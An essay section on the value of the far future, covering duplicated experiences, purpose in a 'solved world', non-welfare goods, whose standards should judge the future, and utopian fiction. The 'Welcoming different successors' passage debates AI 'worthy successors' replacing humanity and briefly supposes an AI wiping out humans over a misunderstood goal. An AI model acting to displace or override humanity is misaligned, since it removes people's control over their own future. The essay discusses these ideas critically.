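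Bostrom argues for Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain, so a hedonist would have no reason to object to it. The universe may also be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain almost certainly exists somewhere already. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause any pain or pleasure. Whether a needle hurt you would also depend on whether some brain in a distant galaxy had ever been in the same state.

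His other argument is that Unification would undermine our evidence about the universe. Astronomers measure the background radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a universe that contains every possible observation, a few unlucky observers will measure 3.1 degrees by mistake. We can trust our measurement because observers who see the true value vastly outnumber the unlucky ones. If Unification were true, they wouldn't, since each distinct experience would occur exactly once.

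Bostrom could find only one explicit discussion of the question, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who defended Unification as part of an argument that there is only one person in all conscious life. Duplication also has a strange consequence. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire in a computer lengthwise. The split alone changes nothing, but once someone slides insulation between the halves, each half could run a different computation if it received different inputs. He concludes that inserting the insulation turns one mind into two. He also argues that with unreliable components there can be a fractional number of identical experiences. On the total view, it seems that people could double the value of a blissful computer by insulating its wires.

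Duplication shows only that there are a thousand experiences. On MacAskill's Saturation View, copies add value, but each additional near-copy eventually adds less. An illustrative formula for the total value of *n* nearly identical lives is *n*/(1 + *n*/1,000,000), where a single life is worth about 1. The table compares this formula with the total view.

| | 1,000 identical lives | A billion identical lives | A billion lives that differ in trivial details | A billion very different lives |
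|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view with Unification | 1 | 1 | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Total view with Duplication | 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Saturation View | 999 | 999,001 | About 1 million | About 1 billion |

On the Saturation View, a thousand identical lives are worth nearly a thousand times as much as one, but a billion are worth only about a million times as much. In a reply to comments on his draft, MacAskill says that two blissful clones seem much better to him than one. He objects to combining Unification with the total view because the ideal future would then consist of a huge number of lives that differ only in tiny, unimportant ways.

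His main argument for variety concerns a single life. Suppose you could live for an enormously long time, either having many different wonderful experiences or repeating the best one without getting bored. He thinks most people would choose the variety. Utilitarians often hold that the boundaries between people don't matter much morally, so he suggests we should want the same variety across the universe. But someone could want her own life to be varied because she wants it to develop, with later parts building on earlier ones. Strangers who never meet don't share a life that could develop in this way. And if a varied life were copied a thousand times, each copy would still be varied.

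An infinite universe is also a problem for the Saturation View, as one of MacAskill's readers pointed out. If every kind of experience already exists infinitely many times, every kind is already saturated, and nothing we do adds value. This closely resembles Bostrom's objection to Unification. MacAskill could count only the experiences that humanity produces, but then his view would have the same problems with stochastic dominance as any view that limits how much difference humanity can make.

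Each side thinks the other would waste much of the future. Suppose the best experience produces 100 units of wellbeing per joule, and a mixture of a thousand kinds of wonderful experience averages 50. A total utilitarian would say that a civilization that chose the mixture had wasted half its resources. Someone who thinks all thousand kinds matter equally, and that there are enough resources to saturate them, would say that a civilization that produced only the best experience had wasted 99.9%. If value is fat-tailed and the mixture averages only 0.1 units, the total utilitarian would also say that 99.9% had been wasted.

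Suppose half the resources are enough to provide so much of every kind of good thing that more would add little for someone who values variety. Moral trade could then give that person nearly everything they want and a total utilitarian at least half of what she wants. People who mainly want to prevent suffering may not want variety at all. *The Reified Referent* warns that valuing variety could push people towards a wider range of good and bad experiences and away from stability and calm.

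### Purpose in a solved world

A civilization could be full of varied and wonderful experiences and still have nothing that anyone needed to do. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about this problem. He imagines that humanity has safely developed AI that does everything better than people can, and that human nature has become fully malleable. Bostrom distinguishes *shallow redundancy*, the end of paid work, from *deep redundancy*, in which even efforts at self-improvement are pointless (Hammerton, 2024). For example, tiny robots could exercise people's bodies during sleep, and brain editing could teach people a language without study.

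Bostrom thinks people could cope with the end of paid work by developing a culture of leisure, with education for hobbies, conversation and the arts. He doesn't expect people's appetite for more to keep them employed. In *The path to utopia* (2024), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, he recalls the economist John Maynard Keynes's prediction, almost a century ago, that growth would leave people with hardly any need to work. People now work perhaps 25% less, and have used most of the gains to consume more, partly to outdo one another. Two billionaires who both want the world's largest yacht can never both be satisfied, but their rivalry won't create any jobs if machines build better yachts than people can.

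Deep redundancy worries him more. He compares the things people have to do, such as earning the rent, to an insect's shell, which gives shape to the soft parts inside. Without such demands, people might become "contented pleasure blobs". Still, he thinks critics underrate pleasure, which he says might be the most important single thing in utopia. People could combine it with what he calls experience texture, such as understanding a deep truth or contemplating something beautiful.

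People could also have activities, by setting themselves goals that rule out shortcuts. A golfer could put the ball in the hole by hand, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Some goals might be less artificial because they come from other people. If your friend wants you to do something yourself, and you want her to be happy, no machine can do it for you. Traditions may also require people to take part in person. Bostrom suspects that there are many "quiet values", such as honoring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape, which we barely notice while there is so much suffering to prevent. He compares them to stars, which we can't see until the Sun sets.

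Scott Alexander tests these proposals in *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten by asking what would satisfy someone who regards easy bliss as cheating. Games would satisfy her if she only wanted a challenge. If she wants to make a real difference, someone could vow to be sad unless she climbs Everest, but Alexander finds this gimmicky. He also doubts that sport would survive, because there would be little reason to hold a weightlifting competition if scientists could predict exactly how much anyone could lift after a given training programme. Religious ritual might lose its mystery if people found out which religion, if any, was true. Alexander prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing, zones where the technology doesn't work and climbers can really die, though visitors would still have chosen that danger.

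Whether people need to make a difference depends on what makes a life meaningful. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value, which people in a solved world couldn't do. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend his theory of meaning against its rivals or explain how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure. Without a way to compare the two, we can't tell whether life in a solved world would be better overall.

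Other critics question whether purpose is as important as Bostrom's readers assume. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) suggests that attachment to purpose is partly cultural. Agatonović (2025) argues that work has traditionally been a way for people to realize themselves, so losing it would mean losing more than income. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson objects more broadly that Bostrom mostly describes what academics in rich Western societies would want, and says little about honor, conquest or having countless descendants, which mattered greatly to many earlier people. Hanson expects future cultures to differ at least as much from ours.

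Hanson's objection is strong if the book is a forecast, but Bostrom asks what would be good, and future people could be wrong about that. His reply to Metz is stronger for some theories of wellbeing than for others. If hedonism is true, a life without purpose is no worse as long as it feels just as good. But if achievement is good in itself and requires difficulty, even a blissful life could lack something important.

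### Goods that may benefit nobody

So far, every candidate for what makes the future good has been something in a person's life. Welfarists think that nothing else can make one future better than another. The philosopher G. E. Moore challenged them in *Principia Ethica* (1903) with two imaginary worlds. One has mountains, rivers, sunsets and everything else beautiful in nature, and the other is a heap of filth. Nobody could ever see either world. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful one to exist.

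Moore was arguing against Henry Sidgwick, who had written in *The Methods of Ethics* that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty that no one could possibly contemplate. A welfarist can add that we can't imagine the beautiful world without imagining what it would be like to look at it, so our enjoyment may explain our preference. Moore thought the value of unseen beauty was negligible compared with that of enjoying beauty. But on a linear view, even a tiny value could add up if civilization left most of the 10<sup>22</sup> reachable stars uninhabited.

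**Diversity.** On the Saturation View, diversity is valuable even when it benefits nobody. In the draft for Forethought, MacAskill shows that two plausible principles together rule out this kind of value. *Pareto* holds that one world is better than another with the same people if someone is better off and nobody is worse off. *Anonymity* holds that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of wellbeing. Suppose three very different people have wellbeing levels of 100, 99 and 98. By Pareto, it would be better if all three were at 100. By Anonymity, that would be as good as three copies of the first person. So the three copies are better than the original three people, despite being less diverse.

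MacAskill keeps both principles only for comparisons that hold variety fixed. He points out that people already value the first *David* more than a replica, and the first journey to the South Pole more than the thousandth. He thinks the same might be true of lives. Elliott Thornley objects that moving from the copies to the varied people makes someone worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill replies that anyone who values art, knowledge or nature for its own sake must also reject strict Pareto.

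This reply shows that Thornley's objection isn't specific to diversity, but a welfarist will readily reject all of these goods together. She can say that variety matters because it helps people learn and gives them more to enjoy. She can also say that communities of clones would be bad because, if deep friendship requires people to differ, the clones would have worse lives. In that case, as one of MacAskill's readers noted, civilization could instead copy whole communities of different people, which seems much less objectionable.

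**Knowledge and achievement.** In *Perfectionism* (1993), the philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that the best human lives develop the capacities that make us human, especially reasoning. He considers knowledge more valuable when it explains many other things, so understanding the laws of motion is better than knowing the number of pebbles on a beach. Achievements are more valuable when they combine many smaller goals in a complex plan. This explains what is wrong with the mind Yudkowsky describes, which feels as if it has made discoveries but has made none.

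A welfarist who holds an objective-list theory of well-being can accept nearly all of this by saying that knowledge and achievement are good for the people who have them. The remaining disagreement is about cases where nobody benefits. Suppose a civilization about to die out could finish a proof that thousands of mathematicians had worked on, but doing so would make its last members slightly less happy. Someone who values the achievement itself could think they should finish it. To agree, a welfarist would need to show that finishing it made somebody's life better, perhaps the lives of the dead mathematicians.

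**Justice and equality.** W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930) compares two worlds with the same totals of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. The virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable in one world, and the reverse is true in the other. Ross thought hardly anyone would hesitate to call the first world better. His example is more convincing than Moore's in one way, because both worlds have people in them and the totals are equal. The welfarist can answer that we favor rewarding virtue because it encourages good behavior, which in reality produces more happiness.

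The view that equality is good in itself faces what Parfit called the levelling down objection. On this view, if some people are blind, blinding everyone else would make the world better in one respect, even though it would help nobody. Some egalitarians accept this but say the harm would be much greater than the gain in equality. A welfarist can avoid the objection by giving more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, which usually favors more equal distributions without treating equality as good in itself. Valuing variety can also conflict with equality, since an unequal world might contain more kinds of lives. MacAskill says that, on his view, greater inequality is never an improvement if variety stays the same.

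**Continuity with the past and future.** In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He thinks many people would lose interest in what they were doing, including cancer research, reform movements and perhaps writing novels. Their own lives would be no shorter, so their interest must have depended on other people living afterwards. This suggests that a long future is valuable partly because it carries on what earlier people cared about. A future of happy people who had forgotten all of it would lack that part of the value.

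In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord takes up Edmund Burke's description of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born. We inherited our languages, knowledge and institutions from some 10,000 generations, and Ord suggests that since we can't repay them, we should pass on what they gave us. The welfarist can accept Scheffler's observation, because the people in his example are worse off when their projects lose their point. She can also explain why we should preserve useful knowledge and institutions. But she can't accept that we have a reason to preserve something just because our ancestors cared about it, if no future person would benefit from it.

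**Wild nature.** In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth spending his final days destroying every plant and animal he can. Most people think he does something wrong, even though nobody will ever miss them. A welfarist who counts animals' welfare can agree if the animals had good lives, but may have to say that destroying the plants is harmless.

She can also challenge the idea that nature should be preserved for its own sake. Bayesian Investor quotes a footnote in which Bostrom imagines aliens who arrive on Earth and insist on preserving the human ecosystem, including the psychopaths who prey on other humans. Humans would not welcome this. Animals in the wild face predators, hunger and disease, so if nature is valuable in itself, that value must be weighed against a great deal of suffering. This objection has less force against someone who wants to preserve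 lifeless planets, where nothing suffers.

### What intuitions about these cases can establish

If someone is confident that Moore's beautiful world is better, and that her own enjoyment doesn't affect her judgement, she has a counterexample to the claim that only welfare matters. But because everything else in Moore's comparison is equal, she learns only that beauty has some value. To learn how much, she would have to decide how many happy lives she would give up for it. If she would give up only one in a billion, a future without unseen beauty could still easily be worth more than 90% of the best feasible future, but it couldn't if she would give up a fifth of all happy lives.

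How much an intuition supports a view depends on whether we would have had the intuition anyway. Humans evolved to get bored, so most of us would probably recoil from a universe of identical lives whether or not variety had intrinsic value. Suppose someone thinks she would be 90% likely to recoil if variety had intrinsic value and 80% likely if it didn't. If she started out 50% confident that it did, her reaction should raise her confidence only to about 53%. MacAskill accepts that variety is often useful and that people have other reasons to hedge, but he finds the uniform world worse even after allowing for both.

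The same doubt applies to hedonism, because evolution would have made us seek pleasure whether or not pleasure was good. A hedonist may reply that she doesn't rely on imaginary cases, since anyone who feels pleasure knows that it is good. Her opponents can say that this shows only that pleasure is good, not that friendship or knowledge isn't.

Shulman and Bostrom both suggest that people might change their minds about hedonium if they had felt anything as intense. This is a fair reason to distrust the disgust of people who have never had such an experience. But someone who came back from one wanting nothing else might say the same things whether she had learned how good it was or it had overwhelmed her judgement, as drugs sometimes do.

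## Whose standards should judge the far future

Suppose that in a thousand years people no longer feel any need for friendship. They work well together, treat each other kindly and enjoy their lives, but nobody prefers one person's company to another's, and nobody is lonely. Most people today would think these descendants had lost one of the best things in life. The descendants might think they are better off without the need for friendship, as a non-smoker is glad not to crave cigarettes.

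To decide who is right, we need a standard. A future might be good because people alive now would endorse it, because its inhabitants do, or because we would endorse it if we understood much more. Or its value might not depend on anyone's approval. These standards usually lead to the same judgment, since hardly anyone would endorse a future of famine and torture, but they lead to different judgments of the friendless future.

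### What people alive now would accept

If the approval of people alive now is the standard, the friendless future is a failure. This judgement is at least as old as Aristotle, who wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that nobody would choose to live without friends, even if he had every other good. Opinions about slavery and marriage have changed greatly since then, but few people would disagree with him about friends.

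Yet people have often been poor judges of later societies. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would be glad that slavery was gone, but even most abolitionists would be disgusted by interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He expects that something about humanity's future will horrify us however good it is, and he doubts that the past should have a veto. He considers showing the predicted outcome to one broad-minded person, a "Last Judge", who could answer only yes or no. But even such a judge might reject the friendless future for the wrong reasons.

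Our horror at a future would still be some evidence that it is bad. Suppose that 30 out of 100 possible futures are bad, and that we would be horrified by 27 of the bad ones and 42 of the 70 good ones. Learning that a future horrifies us would then raise the chance that it is bad from 30% to only 39%. If only 7 of the good futures horrified us, the chance would rise to 79%. We can't easily use history to learn which figures are closer to the truth, because we judge our ancestors' fears by our own values.

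### Whether contentment is enough

People can come to be satisfied with very little, so the descendants' satisfaction doesn't show that their lives are good, even though they know what those lives are like. *Adaptive preferences* are preferences that people unconsciously adjust to fit the options they have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster distinguishes them from preferences that people acquire by learning. If someone moves to the city, comes to prefer it, and still prefers it after returning to the country, she has probably learned something about cities. If her preference switches each time she moves, she is probably just adapting.

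In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme taught them about their situation, they apparently felt no anger about it and didn't think their conditions were unhealthy. Their acceptance was not evidence that the water was good enough.

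The friendless descendants might be like the fox. Perhaps their ancestors spent generations alone on small spacecraft and stopped wanting what they couldn't have. If so, the need for friends might return once the descendants had company. But if the ancestors removed the need by editing their children's genes, company would change nothing. By Elster's test, the descendants' preference would then look settled, although many people would find it more suspicious than the fox's. Digital servants designed to love serving raise the same problem.

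We can't dismiss a preference just because something else caused it. Evolution and our parents gave us our own need for friends without our consent. We could object to designers who removed that need to sell more obedient workers, but that objection doesn't apply to loving parents who removed it only to spare their children loneliness. To object to those parents, we would have to say that a life without friendship is worse, which the descendants deny.

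Nussbaum replies to the problem of adaptation with a list of central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be. One is affiliation with other people. She wants people to have these opportunities but to decide for themselves whether to use them. If the descendants could restore their need for friendship by taking a pill, and knew what it would do, they might have the capability and choose not to use it. But their refusal wouldn't be strong evidence that they were missing nothing, because few of us would take a pill that made us need some new kind of relationship, and we might be missing something too.

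### What we would want if we knew better

People can also be wrong about what they want. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A isn't really helping him. There is a sense in which Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in that sense his *volition*.

Yudkowsky proposes that an extremely powerful AI should start by working out humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. The AI would predict what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together, and it would act where these predicted wishes agree. Humanity's volition could then replace this procedure with something else. To defend including everyone, he considers what he would advise terrorists who were building such an AI and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake.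 He wouldn't want them to rely on their present beliefs, so he thinks he shouldn't rely on his own.

He describes three ways in which a prediction can become less reliable:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's volition is.
- *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person she is now.

A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. Yudkowsky also suggests that the AI should listen to warnings from our distant future selves more readily than to their requests. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That is probably a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, though it may not be a good reason to fill our lives with cheesecake.

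This rule would protect friendship for a while. If our wiser selves would regret losing it, the AI would stop us from editing it out. If they would be glad to be rid of it for reasons we couldn't follow, the AI would be slow to remove it. But within days Yudkowsky decided that the rule shouldn't be part of the starting procedure after all, because it could make the programmers' first choices too hard to undo.

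Yudkowsky's proposal is about what an AI should do, but some philosophers go further and use idealized approval to define value. On this view, something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after some process of idealization, such as learning all the relevant facts, so her idealized approval would make the thing valuable and not merely be evidence of its value.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this view in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). He imagines meeting a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, in which light bounces in complex patterns between tiny mirrors. It can't explain the appeal to him, but says the patterns are "kind of like happiness", though probably not conscious. If Carlsmith could create either this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, he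 wouldn't know whether to trust his idealized self, which might have seen something precious or might have become alien to him.

Idealizers therefore need to say which process counts, and Carlsmith finds problems with every way of choosing one. Full information may not be enough, because people who learn the same things in a different order might end up with different values. If a person chooses the process using her current preferences, those preferences may conflict, and she can't easily discover that they were mistaken. If she leaves the choice to her idealized self, she first needs to know how to idealize herself. Requiring that the person the process produces would approve of it doesn't help either, since someone who has been brainwashed may be grateful for it.

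Suppose a woman spends a century among close friends and then a century without needing any, while a copy of her does the same in the opposite order. Both end up with the same information. If each still prefers the life she had first, the standard gives no single answer about what the woman would want. Learning can also give people new wants. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random pattern in a mathematical game would eventually die out. Nobody could find the computer scientist's want by looking more closely at what the hunter-gatherer cares about now.

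Different processes of reflection might still lead people to the same values if they reflected for long enough, though the arguments for expecting this are weak. Carlsmith thinks even partial agreement could be useful. For example, hardly any plausible version of him would want to torture cats, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. Where his possible selves disagree, he treats them as advisers and thinks he has to decide which to trust.

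One reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that deferring to an idealized self is safe, even if the idealization processes disagree, only for people who are unsure of their values. Someone who is already confident that friendship matters has something to lose by handing the decision to a process that might talk her out of it.

### Value that does not depend on approval

If value doesn't depend on anyone's approval, everyone could be wrong about it, including the woman and her copy. But people who accept this standard still disagree about the friendless future. A hedonist would say that nothing is missing if the descendants are just as happy, while an objective-list theorist would say that they lack a great good.

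We would need some way to find out which standards are right. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argues that evolution strongly influenced what humans value. People who cared about their children and returned favors tended to leave more descendants. Realists then have to explain how this influence relates to the truth about value.

If the evolutionary pressures that shaped our values have no relation to independent evaluative truths, our values would match those truths only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If evolution did lead us towards the truth, realists need to show that our ancestors' values helped them survive because those values were true. Street thinks it is simpler and better to say that caring for children helped people reproduce, whether or not it was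 independently good.

Friendship fits her argument well. Friends share food, nurse each other through illness and take each other's side in fights, so humans would probably have come to value friendship even if it had no value of its own. But if engineers removed the descendants' need for friends, the descendants' indifference is no better evidence of whether friendship has value of its own than our attachment is.

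Realists have replied that people can correct what evolution gave them, as they did in physics. Street answers that we evaluate some values using others, and evolution influenced those too. The philosopher David Enoch argues instead that if survival is usually good, then evolution, by pushing us towards survival, would also have pushed our beliefs roughly towards the truth. This works only if we assume at the start that survival is good, and Street would ask how we learned that.

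Street's argument shows only that we would probably be bad at detecting independent value, not that it doesn't exist. She concludes that value depends on our attitudes. Anyone who agrees with her has to decide whether present, future or idealized attitudes count, and so faces the earlier difficulties again.

### Taking humanity's side

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought it was a mistake to look for a standard outside human life. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), he argues that the universe has no point of view from which human beings could be important or unimportant. They are important to us, and we need no further justification for caring about them. When we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we try to rescue them without first asking how rational or self-aware they are.

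Many utilitarians appeal to an ideal observer who knows about all the suffering in the world and cares about it equally. Bernard Williams thinks that anyone who took on all that suffering, even for a few seconds, would find it unbearable, and would destroy the planet if she acted on what she felt. He concludes that our inability to care equally about everything is necessary for staying sane rather than a bias we should correct.

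He then imagines benevolent, reasonable aliens who are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence leads to conflict, so they plan to painlessly remove some of our peculiarities. Friendship might be one of them, because friends form factions. Williams expects utilitarians to side with the aliens, while other people would resist in the name of humanity. He thinks loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already use, although we rarely notice it because no other species on Earth can argue with us. *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a Speaking of Research post defending animal experiments, quotes his closing question, "Which side are you on?"

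But people are loyal to many groups, and some of those loyalties are indefensible. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against Julian Savulescu, who objects that species membership is arbitrary and that favoring one's own species is too much like racism. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, contains a simpler objection, that people who deny that humans matter more are also judging from a human point of view, so they don't need to assume a cosmic one. Williams shows that loyalty to humanity makes sense, but not how much it should weigh against the interests of other beings.

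It is also unclear what someone loyal to humanity should want for the far future. The friendless descendants might be fully human biologically, while AI systems might form deep friendships and treasure our novels about friendship. Someone loyal to the species would then favor the descendants, but someone loyal to what humans now value might favor the AI systems.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gives a different reason for partiality in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He thinks we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even if we could replace them with something somewhat better. He uses his Oxford college as an example, but friendship may be a clearer one, since few people would swap an old friend for a slightly kinder and funnier stranger. So someone could admit that our successors would be better than us and still want humanity to continue.

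Cohen accepts that a large enough gain can justify replacing something. On a linear view, the gain from better successors could be billions of times larger than anything humans could achieve on Earth. His argument might also support preserving the descendants' way of life once they had lived happily without friendship for a thousand years, because it would then be the existing one.

### Welcoming different successors

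Other people hope that something better will replace us. Daniel Faggella, who hosts the podcast The Trajectory, calls an AI a *worthy successor* if it is so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. In the episode *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the astronomer Martin Rees describes humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligent design. The title makes stepping aside conditional on the AIs being conscious. Someone who thinks consciousness is essential would not consider an AI a worthy successor if it felt nothing and wiped us out while pursuing a goal it had misunderstood.

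Faggella's definition appeals to what *you* would gladly prefer, so it leaves open whose approval counts. Some successors might also be too different for us to judge. *Superhuman Moral Standing*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, considers beings whose capacities we could understand no better than a sea turtle understands cryptocurrency. Those capacities might give them a higher kind of moral standing than ours. But if we can't understand what makes such beings special, we can't easily tell them from powerful beings that are worth very little. The galaxy-sized Carlsmith poses the same problem.

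Moorhouse uses "humanity forever" to name the view that great futures must be recognizably human in their values. People who hold this view might find a future run by AI successors empty, even if the successors reflected carefully on morality and did nothing we would find offensive. He contrasts it with the view that great futures must be radically different from the present, and he counts Faggella's position as one version of the latter.

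Robin Hanson thinks that people who worry about AI often want too much control over the values of the future. Carlsmith finds parts of this criticism unconvincing but thinks it points to a real discomfort. If a future is nearly worthless unless its values closely match ours, we have reason to fear other humans as well as AI, because their values differ from ours too. The example of descendants without friends shows why keeping humans in charge might not preserve what supporters of "humanity forever" care about.

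Moorhouse expects the two sides to agree about avoiding obvious catastrophes and to disagree, perhaps profoundly, about what should come next. He thinks they may be able to compromise. Dividing up space could work for someone who only wants friendship to survive somewhere, but not for someone who thinks every mind without friends is a tragedy.

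## What fiction and thought experiments show

The descendants without friends differ from us in only one respect, so our reaction to them is some evidence of how much we value friendship. Novelists have long used imagined societies in the same way. But their societies usually differ from ours in many respects, so it can be hard to tell which detail a reader is reacting to.

### What work is for

In Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), a rich young Bostonian falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in the year 2000. The nation is now the only employer, and everyone has the same income and serves in an "industrial army" from age 21 to 45. The hardest jobs have the shortest hours, to attract enough volunteers. Anyone who refuses to work goes to prison on bread and water. Bellamy's citizens see work as a duty and look forward to retiring.

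The English designer and socialist William Morris disliked the book. He thought socialists should try to make work pleasant rather than get it over with, and he wrote *News from Nowhere* (1890) partly as a reply. In his future England, machines do the tedious jobs, and people make hay, build and carve because they enjoy it. When a visitor asks why anyone works without pay, an old man answers, "The reward of labour is life." Some people there worry that they will run out of work.

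If machines could do every job, Bellamy's citizens could retire at 21 and would lose very little, while Morris's would lose much of what makes them happy. A reader who would mind the change in one book but not the other has learned something about what she thinks work is for. But the books also disagree about cities, factories and central government, so she may simply prefer Morris's riverside meadows.

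Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), are set in a society where machines can do everything. Artificial Minds far more intelligent than humans run its ships and habitats, nobody needs money, and people live for centuries in excellent health. In *Look to Windward* (2000), a composer learns that the Mind running his world could convincingly imitate his music, and asks what the point of composing is. The Mind compares him to climbers who struggle for days up a mountain and find people who flew there having a picnic at the top. The climbers could have flown too, but they wanted to climb.

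Bostrom's defense of games in *Deep Utopia* won't satisfy someone who wants her efforts to matter. Iain M. Banks usually gives such people a job outside the Culture, the utopia in his novels that is run by AIs called Minds. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a bored champion gets to do something important because a cruel alien empire chooses its rulers through a game, and the Minds want a human to enter. His purpose depends on other people's misery, so he would be bored again if every civilization were as pleasant as the Culture.

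### Happiness at a price

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), most people are content but have very little freedom. The state grows children in bottles, conditions them to like the work it has chosen for them, and supplies a drug called soma to relieve bad moods. An outsider, the Savage, tells the Controller Mustapha Mond that he wants God, poetry, danger and freedom. Mond replies that the Savage is claiming "the right to be unhappy", along with the rights to have cancer, catch typhoid and be tortured, and the Savage says he claims them all.

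Most readers take the Savage's side, which is awkward for hedonists, since nearly everyone in Huxley's world feels fine. But hedonists can reply that soma and casual sex are not the best experiences anyone could design, and that the state deliberately stunts the lower castes before birth. Readers may be objecting to the shallow pleasures or the stunting, rather than to happiness without freedom. Huxley also makes the Savage accept typhoid in order to have poetry. Mond argues that great tragedies need an unstable society, but a free society could surely cure typhoid and still have Shakespeare. In a 1946 foreword, Huxley wrote that he would now offer the Savage a third choice, a sane community.

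Ursula K. Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973) describes a better city that requires a smaller sacrifice. Omelas is joyful, and its people are intelligent and cultured. Its happiness depends on keeping one child locked in a filthy cellar, and would end if anyone comforted the child. All the citizens know this, and most come to accept it, but a few walk out of the city and don't come back.

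Le Guin credited the idea to the American philosopher William James. In *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), James imagined a world better than the utopias of Bellamy, Morris and the French socialist Charles Fourier, in which millions are happy on condition that one lost soul is tortured alone. He thought it would be hideous to enjoy happiness "deliberately accepted as the fruit of such a bargain", and took this as evidence that some of our moral feelings don't come from weighing pleasures and pains.

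On the total view, Omelas is an excellent city and far better than any real one, since many more children suffer in real cities. Even on a separate view, where a small amount of bad can spoil a future, one child's suffering would hardly matter if the view's ceiling were set in units of whole common-sense utopias. Suppose instead that the child suffered just as much from an incurable disease, and that this did nothing for the city. Hardly anyone would think that a reason to leave. Omelas seems to repel people because its citizens use the child and live off the result. That may be a good reason not to live there, even though leaving doesn't help the child, but it isn't obviously a reason to think the world would be better without Omelas.

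Le Guin also wrote a utopia with ordinary faults. In *The Dispossessed* (1974), anarchists have lived for generations on the dry moon Anarres without property, government or prisons. They share what they have, even in a famine. But a jealous senior colleague holds up the physicist Shevek's work, work postings separate him from his partner for years, and people who offend public opinion suffer for it even when they have broken no law. Many readers find Anarres more believable than Bellamy's Boston, perhaps because they can imagine people disagreeing there. But Le Guin made the moon poor, so the novel can't show whether its people would keep sharing if they were rich.

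### Why described utopias repel

In *What Makes a Life Significant?*, a lecture published in 1899, James describes his visit to something like a utopia. Chautauqua was a summer resort in New York State devoted to education and self-improvement, with a college, music, sports, good drains, and no crime or poverty. He went for a day and stayed for a happy week, yet on leaving he was surprised to feel relief and found himself wishing for "something primordial and savage". He decided that Chautauqua lacked any sense of people struggling against danger. Soon afterwards he saw a workman high up on a building and realized that ordinary laborers faced danger with courage every day. He concluded that a significant life needs both an ideal and the effort and courage to pursue it.

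His week shows that a place can be delightful to visit and still not be somewhere one would want to live. Most utopian novels offer the reader only a visit. Bellamy's hero and Morris's spend much of their time listening to locals explain how things work, so we see the institutions through someone who has no old friends there and nothing he needs to do. This could make a society seem emptier than it would to its inhabitants, or it could hide faults, as a week at Chautauqua nearly did.

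George Orwell (1943), in *Can Socialists Be Happy?*, published under the name John Freeman, argues that people can describe happiness only by contrast. The Cratchits in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* are convincingly happy because they rarely have enough to eat. Without such a contrast, he finds depictions of happiness dreary, including Morris's England, with its "watery melancholy", and the Christian heaven. He compares the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache, just as poor and overworked people imagined heaven as endless rest and streets of gold.

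If he is right, a described utopia is better evidence of what its author lacked than of what would be good forever. Lasting happiness could still be possible, since someone who eats well every day can enjoy dinner, even if a writer may need to be hungry to describe a goose dinner vividly.

Holden Karnofsky's *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021) gives contrast as only part of the explanation. He thinks detailed utopias sound dull because they leave out the challenges and conflicts through which people form relationships. They sound homogeneous because any particular way of life appeals to only a few people, and describing one makes it seem compulsory. They sound alien because we value many things about our lives that we can't easily name, so we notice only that something is missing. His example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community. Four hours of work a day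 followed by tennis and music sounds like an improvement, but Karnofsky can't help picturing fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain.

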